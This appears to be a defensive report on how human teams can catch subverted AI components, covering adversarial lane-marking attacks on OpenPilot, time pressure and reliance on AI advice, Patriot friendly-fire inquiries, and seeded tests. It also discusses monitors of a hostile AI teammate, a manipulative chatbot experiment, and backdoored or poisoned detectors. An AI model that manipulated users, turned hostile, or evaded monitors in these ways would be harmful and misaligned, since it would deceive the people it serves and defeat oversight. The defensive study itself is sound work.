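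The target was OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and the attackers knew everything about it. They edited the patches into 40 clips of real driving, attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, and simulated the car's path. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a commonly used average for drivers' reaction time to a hazard. Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the markings were, and the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average. At 72 km/h, the car would travel about 32 metres after leaving its lane before a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react responded.

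The driver could still prevent the accident by taking over before the car swerves, but they would have to be suspicious of a dirty patch of road. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter would have taken over before the attack took effect, even with the most visible markings.

The car's other safety features did not make up for the driver's slowness. Sato and colleagues fed the false lane data directly into the software of a real Toyota, which hit cardboard obstacles in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten runs without it. The lane-departure warning did not go off because it relied on the same lane detection, which made this a common-cause failure. The collision warning came on in five runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes never engaged.

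Printed patches misled the camera in a 1:12 scale model, but nobody drove a real car over a full-size patch. The results also cover only one company's system, in versions now several years old. The 2.5-second reaction time is a general average. A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel the swerve and resist it sooner, but even someone who reacted in half that time would usually be too late.

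### Advice under time pressure

Analysts and doctors usually have seconds or minutes to consider a machine's advice, which may not be enough time to check it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one about 20% and a wrong one about 20%, so on its own it would have averaged 0.70.

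In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no clock or with timers showing a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. In the table, "Poor advice followed" is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that matched the participant's answer.

| Arrangement | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Poor advice followed, no timer | Poor advice followed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
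| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix of all three | 0.73 | 0.73 | 50% | 44% |

Time pressure clearly increased reliance on poor advice when the advice came with the puzzle (p = 0.008). The increase was small and uncertain when participants had to answer first, and there was no increase in the mixed group.

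Time pressure hardly changed accuracy in any group that received advice, because most of the advice was good and people in a hurry also followed it. Without advice, time pressure lowered the average score by 0.15. The AI therefore protects people from the effects of time pressure as long as it makes only its usual mistakes. But if people follow 59% of an attacker's wrong advice instead of 41%, the same attack leads to a wrong action about 1.4 times as often. A manager who looked only at average scores on ordinary cases would miss this, because those scores barely change.

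Those percentages probably overstate how often people accept plainly wrong advice, because a second-best medicine still treated the alien and was easy to accept. The participants were also members of the public solving puzzles with nothing serious at stake, and all the information they needed was on the screen.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers found no clear effect of time pressure on how often people followed poor advice. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the advice with the puzzle followed 56% of poor advice when timed and 51% when not (p = 0.13). After working against the clock once, participants kept up the faster pace when the timers were removed. If analysts do the same, a rush could still affect their work after it ends.

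Swaroop and colleagues also describe two related studies. Rastogi and colleagues found that people given more time followed an AI's recommendation less closely and used more of their own knowledge. Cao and colleagues studied people who answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time for the first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the advice, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it.

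These findings could all be explained by people in a hurry choosing whatever takes the least effort. They accept advice that comes before they have answered, but keep their own answer if the advice comes afterward. Keeping their answer protects them from bad advice but also leads them to ignore good advice. In the image cell, the analyst sees the detector's box together with the picture, the arrangement in which time pressure increased reliance the most.

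### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Nobody had attacked the system, and its software classified targets using programmed criteria rather than criteria learned from data. The case is still useful because official inquiries examined how much the software, procedures, training and lack of time each contributed.

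On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an air-defence battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew. The Ministry of Defence published the British inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

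| Contribution | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Software | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them |
| Equipment | The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery lacked one set of IFF codes |
| Procedure | The rules for firing in self-defence did too little to protect friendly aircraft |
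| Training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms |
| Time | The crew had about one minute to decide |

One minute is longer than the 45-second check in the earlier example, but this crew had very little information to check against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. More time would therefore have helped mainly because the software could have corrected the classification.

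US Central Command's investigators blamed the misidentification on the IFF failure and found that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed on both points but also counted the rules among the causes.

On 2 April, two batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile, and the shootdown killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary left out which procedures they broke and why both batteries made the same mistake, so nobody can separate the causes as the British inquiry did for the Tornado. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, quotes a spokeswoman as saying no disciplinary action was warranted.

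The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, criticised the poor performance of identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, which training exercises had already exposed, and the weak links between air-defence units. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. The board judged this suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for the 2003 Iraq war, in which the batteries engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft.

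Some of the same problems recurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another during an attack by Houthi forces in Yemen. The Navy's investigation, described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the ship's IFF was not working and that the sailors on watch didn't know it. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its strike group. The investigators still held the commanding officer responsible, because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing.

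### The pace of targeting and cyber defence in 2026

US Central Command reported striking 1,000 targets in Iran on the opening day, according to Vision of Humanity, and the military had announced more than 2,000 after four days, according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). CSIS estimated that the rate had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks (cited in Al-Monitor, 2026). These figures are consistent with the average of roughly 340 a day over the first 38 days. By comparison, the US-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit its first 3,000 targets.

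Software has probably contributed to this pace, though Airwars says its exact role is unclear. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven can read damage assessments after a strike and produce a new list of targets within minutes. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports that a newer tool is meant to give commanders new options in seconds. Finding targets used to limit the pace of a campaign. Airwars cites a report in the Israeli magazine +972 that, before October 2023, Israel's air force ran out of targets of military value when it struck 100 to 200 a day. If software removes that limit, human review is likely to limit the pace instead.

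There is far less evidence on how long people spend reviewing each target. Officers supposedly review every target before a strike, but Klare quotes a researcher's concern that automation bias could make approval "a mere formality". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. None of these accounts gives a measured review time for US strikes. +972 reported that Israeli operators spent very little time reviewing AI-selected targets.

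Review time cannot be calculated from the number of strikes alone either. At 340 targets a day, a single officer on duty around the clock would have about four minutes for each target, while 50 officers working eight hours each would have about 70 minutes. Planners may also have approved many of the opening day's targets long before the war, and reviewers may have rejected others that never appeared in the totals. Judging whether the reviews were adequate would require the number of reviewers, the time they spent on each target and the share they rejected.

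The US Army says human analysts can't respond fast enough to some cyber threats, and it plans to counter these with AI agents under Project Griffin, as Lawrence reported. The Army's principal cyber adviser said the agents would respond together with a human operator, or perhaps in future on their own. To prepare, 15 technology companies helped the Pentagon work through a scenario in which an enemy launches thousands of autonomous attacks at once.

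Army Cyber Command's current practice is more cautious. Its operators check an agent's work and retrain it before moving on to the next task, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The commander said none of the agents had strayed so far and he plans to reduce the restrictions on them gradually. As long as every task must be checked, the agents can work no faster than the people who check them. The reports do not specify how long a check takes or how the command will decide when one is no longer needed.

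### When speed is worth the risk

Delaying an engagement to check a track also carries risk. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success. If crews had stopped to verify every track, they might have let a missile through.

Whether to wait depends on how likely the threat is to be real. Suppose a missile would kill ten people if it hit, and waiting 20 seconds raises its chance of hitting by ten percentage points. If the track is really a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, firing at once kills them, while waiting reveals the mistake. With p as the chance that the track is a missile, the expected deaths are

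from waiting: p × 0.10 × 10 = p

from firing at once: (1 − p) × 2

With these invented numbers, waiting leads to fewer deaths whenever p is below two thirds. Under heavy missile attack, p would be high, and training crews to fire early would make sense. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, which made a mistake much more likely, but crews were still trained for heavy attack. An attacker who can make p look higher than it is, for instance by corrupting the software's classification, can cause crews following a sensible rule for firing quickly to fire on their own side.

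The need to check before acting also depends on whether the team can reverse the action. Checking afterwards may be reasonable when blocking a network connection, but not when firing a missile.

Automation can also give people more time for hard cases. If the detector in the first example could reliably settle 180 of the 240 hourly items on its own, the analyst could give each of the other 60 a full 45-second check and have 15 minutes left. This is much better than fully checking only a third of all items, provided nobody is manipulating the detector. An attacker would try to get the decoy into the group of 180, which no one would normally check. If the analyst used the spare 15 minutes to check 20 of those items at random, a decoy there would have a one-in-nine chance of a full check.

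## Team procedures that help people catch a subverted component

An analyst with 15 spare minutes in the hour still has to decide which items to check and find something to check them against. A team procedure can help by giving the analyst independent evidence, more time or a stronger reason to look. Most procedures take time, so a busy team can't apply them all to every item. But they can work even when nobody knows what kind of attack to expect.

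### Judging before seeing the advice

The image cell could show the analyst the picture without the detector's box, record the analyst's answer, and only then reveal the box. The answer would be independent of the detector, and any disagreement would be a reason to look again.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this arrangement and two others that force people to deliberate. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to see it.

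| Arrangement | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forced deliberation | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to deliberate more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants rated these designs as more complex. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, the designs significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

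*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger test of answering first. The study randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it or without it. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first had 1.91 times the odds of a fully correct answer compared with those who saw the advice first. For example, if 40% of the advice-first group had given fully correct answers (an invented figure), about 56% of the judge-first group would have done so. Judging first also lowered the odds of copying the misleading advice in full by 60%.

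When the advice was good, judging before seeing it lowered the odds of a correct answer by 18%. This could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a 40% fall to a 13% rise. Judging first may still make people less accurate if they then stick to their own answer.

Many official systems use the opposite order. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 3.2% also covers prisoners with lower ratings. In two experiments modelled on this system, participants judged defendants' guilt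 less accurately if they saw a wrong AI assessment before giving their own.

Changing the order is easy in software. The veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022) worked for a company that was considering both orders for everyday use. The main drawback is time. If an analyst needs 20 seconds to read a bare picture, reading the 240 that arrive every hour would take 80 minutes. The cell could ask for a first answer only on a random sample and on items that might lead to a strike.

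Judging first should also help with missing boxes, because the analyst searches the picture before learning that the detector found nothing. It would do little against an inflatable truck, which looks the same with or without a box.

### Questions and warnings

Teams can also force deliberation by making people answer questions about the machine's output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

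People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if questions. But neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions, and combining the two exercises did not help. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. The evidence for the paper's conclusion that the assumptions exercise reduces overreliance is therefore weak. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, so a team shouldn't choose a design just because its analysts like it.

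Warnings from a separate program did better in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The chatbot tried to manipulate them on 10 of its 28 turns, for instance by flattering them or praising the worse of two hotels. A second model checked the conversation for manipulation.

| Help given | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
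|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a practice exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no help. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received this warning. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply does harm, but it gives no reason to ask people for the extra effort. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

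The warnings worked even though the second model gave each person about four warnings on harmless turns and missed about one in eight manipulative turns. A warning signals when to be suspicious, whereas a routine question takes the same time whether or not anything is wrong.

Participants could also flag manipulative messages, but 80% flagged none, and the warnings did not noticeably change this. People can therefore resist manipulation without reporting it. A team that waits for its analysts to report an attack may never get a report, even if the analysts have started to ignore the compromised machine.

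### Raw data and a second sensor

Access to the full footage helps with missed trucks only if somebody looks at frames without boxes. Suppose an attack hides ten trucks a day, each in one frame, and the analyst reviews a random 2% of the frames without boxes. The chance that the sample includes at least one hidden truck is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% in a day and 87% in ten days. Random sampling works well for exposing an attack that continues for weeks, but it will usually miss a single truck.

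A second sensor can supply evidence that the camera can't. Suppose half the boxes in a valley mark real trucks and half mark inflatable ones, and radar gets a strong return from 90% of the real trucks but only 20% of the inflatable ones. After a strong return, the chance that a truck is real rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%. After a weak one, it falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11%. If the enemy fits the inflatable trucks with metal reflectors, so that 90% of them also give a strong return, the chance stays at 50% whichever return the analyst sees.

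The cell also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If the software accepts whichever reading has the higher confidence score, an attacker only has to make the corrupted sensor report higher confidence. Holding the item for the analyst to review is safer, though each hold takes up the analyst's time.

A second photograph from another angle is a weaker check. It may show that a truck has no back, but if the same model labels both photographs, one backdoor could affect both labels (a common-cause failure).

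### Matching the check to the risk

The likely harm from acting on a false item is a better guide to what needs checking than the model's uncertainty, because a decoy can get a high confidence score.

Suppose that 20 of the cell's 240 hourly items could lead to a strike, while the rest only update a map. At 45 seconds each, full checks take 15 minutes for those 20 items and another 22.5 minutes for a random 30 of the others. That leaves about seven seconds for each of the remaining 190. The cell accepts that some false entries will reach the map. If the commander later wants to strike an item that didn't get a full check, the cell must do one first.

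The category has to depend on the proposed action. If it depended on the model's label, an attacker who could change that label from "rocket launcher" to "farm vehicle" could also trigger the weaker check.

For the 20 most serious items, the cell could add a second analyst, who should see neither the detector's box nor the first analyst's answer. In the flying experiment described earlier, pairs missed as many events as individuals, so a second person who only watches the first may add little. Software should choose the second analyst at random, as with two-person approval of model changes. Separate readings double the staff time needed for each item, and a good decoy can still fool both analysts.

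### Seeded tests

A *seeded test* is a known false case that a team places among real work to measure whether people catch it. Many airports use a form called *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Real threats are so rare that security screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the tests also expose screeners to threats more often, which should help screeners notice them. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few test images must retrain and pass an exam before returning to work as screeners.

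The tests take a little time but give people a stronger reason to look. They provide no evidence about whether any particular real item is false.

A team needs a lot of tests to measure detection precisely. If an analyst catches 35 of 50 false cases, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

[h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

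where h is the measured rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96. With h = 0.70 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 56% to 81%. A colleague who catches 40 of 50 may therefore be no better. To narrow the interval to about five points either side of 70%, the team would need roughly 320 tests. An analyst who handles 480 items a shift, one in 100 of them a test, would take ten shifts to complete 50 tests and 67 shifts to complete 320. Combining the whole team's results is faster, but it can hide one person's poor performance.

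Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and her co-authors had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 test images. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found that screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some images, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images with a threat inside a bag, 8% had such problems, compared with 65% of those with a threat among loose items in a tray.

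Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the test images. Even if they caught every unrealistic image just by recognising it as a test, they caught (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 ≈ 82% of the realistic ones, so recognition alone would not have inflated the result very much. Detection of real bombs could be well below 82%, because a terrorist would try to hide the bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues also think the tests probably overstate detection of real threats. But they consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on the tests also do better on a certification exam.

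Familiar tests would be more misleading for a team whose attacker can invent new methods. If analysts catch 90% of the usual test decoys but only 50% of an unfamiliar type, much of the 90% reflects familiarity with the tests. A team should therefore keep introducing new types of decoy and record the results from each type's first appearance separately.

The image cell would also need tests with missing boxes. A program could take a frame with a known truck, remove the detector's box and record whether the analyst finds the truck. It must then keep every test off the commander's map and out of the training data, because false cases can spread. In Maryland, an alert brought armed police to a school even though it had been cancelled. Someone outside the cell should hold the list of tests, because an insider who can read it could pass every test and still let an attack through.

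### Monitoring a teammate's behaviour

A separate program can also monitor a teammate's behavior over time, and it needs people's attention only when it raises an alarm. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar and colleagues tested language models as monitors, using records of the trivia game in which an AI assistant turned hostile after ten honest rounds. The models received the players' chat, everyone's choices and how the players divided their points, but not the questions or the wording of the answers.

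| Rounds seen at once | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | o3 | 82.0% of cases classified correctly |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51.2%, about the same as guessing |
| 5 | o3 | 82.4% |
| 1 | All models without fine-tuning | No hostile rounds detected |
| 1 | GPT-4.1 mini after fine-tuning | All hostile rounds detected, 17.8% of honest rounds wrongly flagged |

The ten-round test had only 50 cases, so 82% is about 41 correct, with a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 90%. When given a single round, the models without fine-tuning always classified the assistant as honest. Fine-tuning on 50 labelled rounds corrected this, but a team facing a new attack would have no labelled examples of it.

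To reduce false alarms, Musaffar and his co-authors tried waiting for several flagged rounds before classifying the assistant as hostile. A threshold of three gave the best accuracy, about 78%. But if 17.8% of honest rounds raise an alarm independently of one another, an honest assistant has about a 26% chance of triggering at least three alarms in ten rounds and an 85% chance in 25. A monitor that runs for months would have to count only recent alarms, because a running total would eventually classify every assistant as hostile.

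The paper is inconsistent about whether the monitoring models knew the right answers. According to its main text, the researchers withheld them, but the instructions in its appendix include the correct option for each round. If the models did receive the answers, they could count the assistant's mistakes. The image cell couldn't do that until somebody had established whether each truck was real.

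No live team has used these monitors, and the attacker in the records wasn't trying to evade one. A monitor is also a learned component, so an attacker may try to deceive or poison it too. It is best suited to prompting people to look more closely, as the warnings about the manipulative chatbot did.

### Bait tasks in DASH

Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combine behavioural monitoring with seeded tests, which they call bait tasks, for every member of a team. In their simulation, ground vehicles photograph objects, an AI agent identifies them and a human analyst helps with uncertain cases. A command centre, which they assume to be secure, gives each member a trust score:

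T = (c + 10) / (n + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

Here n is the number of tasks the member has done, c is the number on which the member agreed with the consensus, and t is the time elapsed. When T falls below 0.3, the centre sets a bait task whose answer it already knows. A vehicle must photograph a planted object, the AI agent must deal with a false detection, and the analyst must classify a picture that others have already verified. A member who passes returns to full trust. If a member fails, a standby takes over while the centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI agent or replaces the analyst.

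Under the heaviest attack, a team without these defences succeeded in fewer than 10% of missions. The paper gives the full system's success rate as about 80% in its abstract, 70% in its results and 60% in its conclusion. In a separate comparison with a moderate attack rate and very vulnerable members, the full system succeeded in over 80% of missions, compared with about 60% for a version without bait tasks. The paper's conclusion puts the operating overhead at 20–30%.

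The trust score reacts slowly. A member who disagrees with the consensus every time needs 24 tasks to fall below 0.3 (10/34 ≈ 0.29). If each task takes one unit of time, a member who is wrong half the time needs more than 500 tasks. A detector with a backdoor triggered by a few marked trucks would lose almost no trust. The centre also lowers the trust scores of everyone involved when the AI agent and the analyst disagree, so an analyst who correctly rejects a compromised model's label is penalised along with the model. Setting some bait tasks at random would avoid relying on the score.

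Removing people for failing one bait task is also harsh. An honest analyst who misreads 10% of pictures would fail one bait task in ten, and would lose their place at the first failure. One failure justifies a second test, but it is very weak evidence of disloyalty.

These results come from a simulation with no real people, vehicles or attackers. Wan and colleagues set the chance that an attack would succeed at 30% against a vehicle, 10% against the AI agent and 5% against the analyst in the main runs. In the simulation, attackers never learned to recognise bait and analysts never resented it. The results suggest that the parts of the system can work together under these assumptions. Tests with real vehicles and operators are planned.

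### When to stop and what to fall back on

If a check raises doubts about the detector, the cell has to decide whether to stop using it. The meal experiment gives a rough idea of what stopping costs. Its averages imply that people who saw the advice at once chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the AI was right and 8% when it was wrong. People without the AI managed about 40% and 49% on the same questions. If q is the share of advice that is wrong, the two groups do equally well when

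0.72(1 − q) + 0.08q = 0.40(1 − q) + 0.49q

which gives q ≈ 0.44. The AI would have to be wrong almost half the time before people did better without it. With forced deliberation, the figure rises to about 55%. Both figures assume that people wouldn't change their behaviour as the AI got worse, and that every error matters equally. If an attack affects only the cases that could lead to a strike, the cell should stop using the detector for those cases at a much lower overall error rate.

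A rule that makes it too easy to stop using a detector also helps an attacker who wants the team to abandon a good one. A few obvious decoys might be enough to trigger the rule. A graded rule would be harder to exploit. One unexplained disagreement could put a single item on hold, while several in an hour could suspend strikes that rely on the detector but leave its boxes on the screen. If the model's digital fingerprint doesn't match that of the approved version, the cell should take the model out of service immediately.

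Anyone on the team should normally be able to pause an irreversible action, and resuming it should require a second person's agreement. But when a missile may be on its way, even a short pause can lead to deaths, so commanders need to set the rule for each task in advance.

A standby component is useful only if it doesn't share the fault of the one it replaces. DASH keeps three spare AI agents, but if they were trained on the same poisoned data, switching to one would not remove the fault. An older version of the detector is safe only if it predates the poisoning. A model from another supplier would be a better choice, though it could share some of the same weaknesses.

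Falling back on people requires enough staff and practice. If an analyst can search only a quarter as much road without the detector, the cell must either call in three more analysts or stop watching three quarters of the roads. The commander should decide before an emergency which roads have priority. Regular shifts without the detector would help prevent analysts from losing their skills, as doctors in the Polish colonoscopy clinics may have begun to do. The cell could also run the detector on the footage from those shifts afterwards and investigate every truck that the analysts found and the detector missed.
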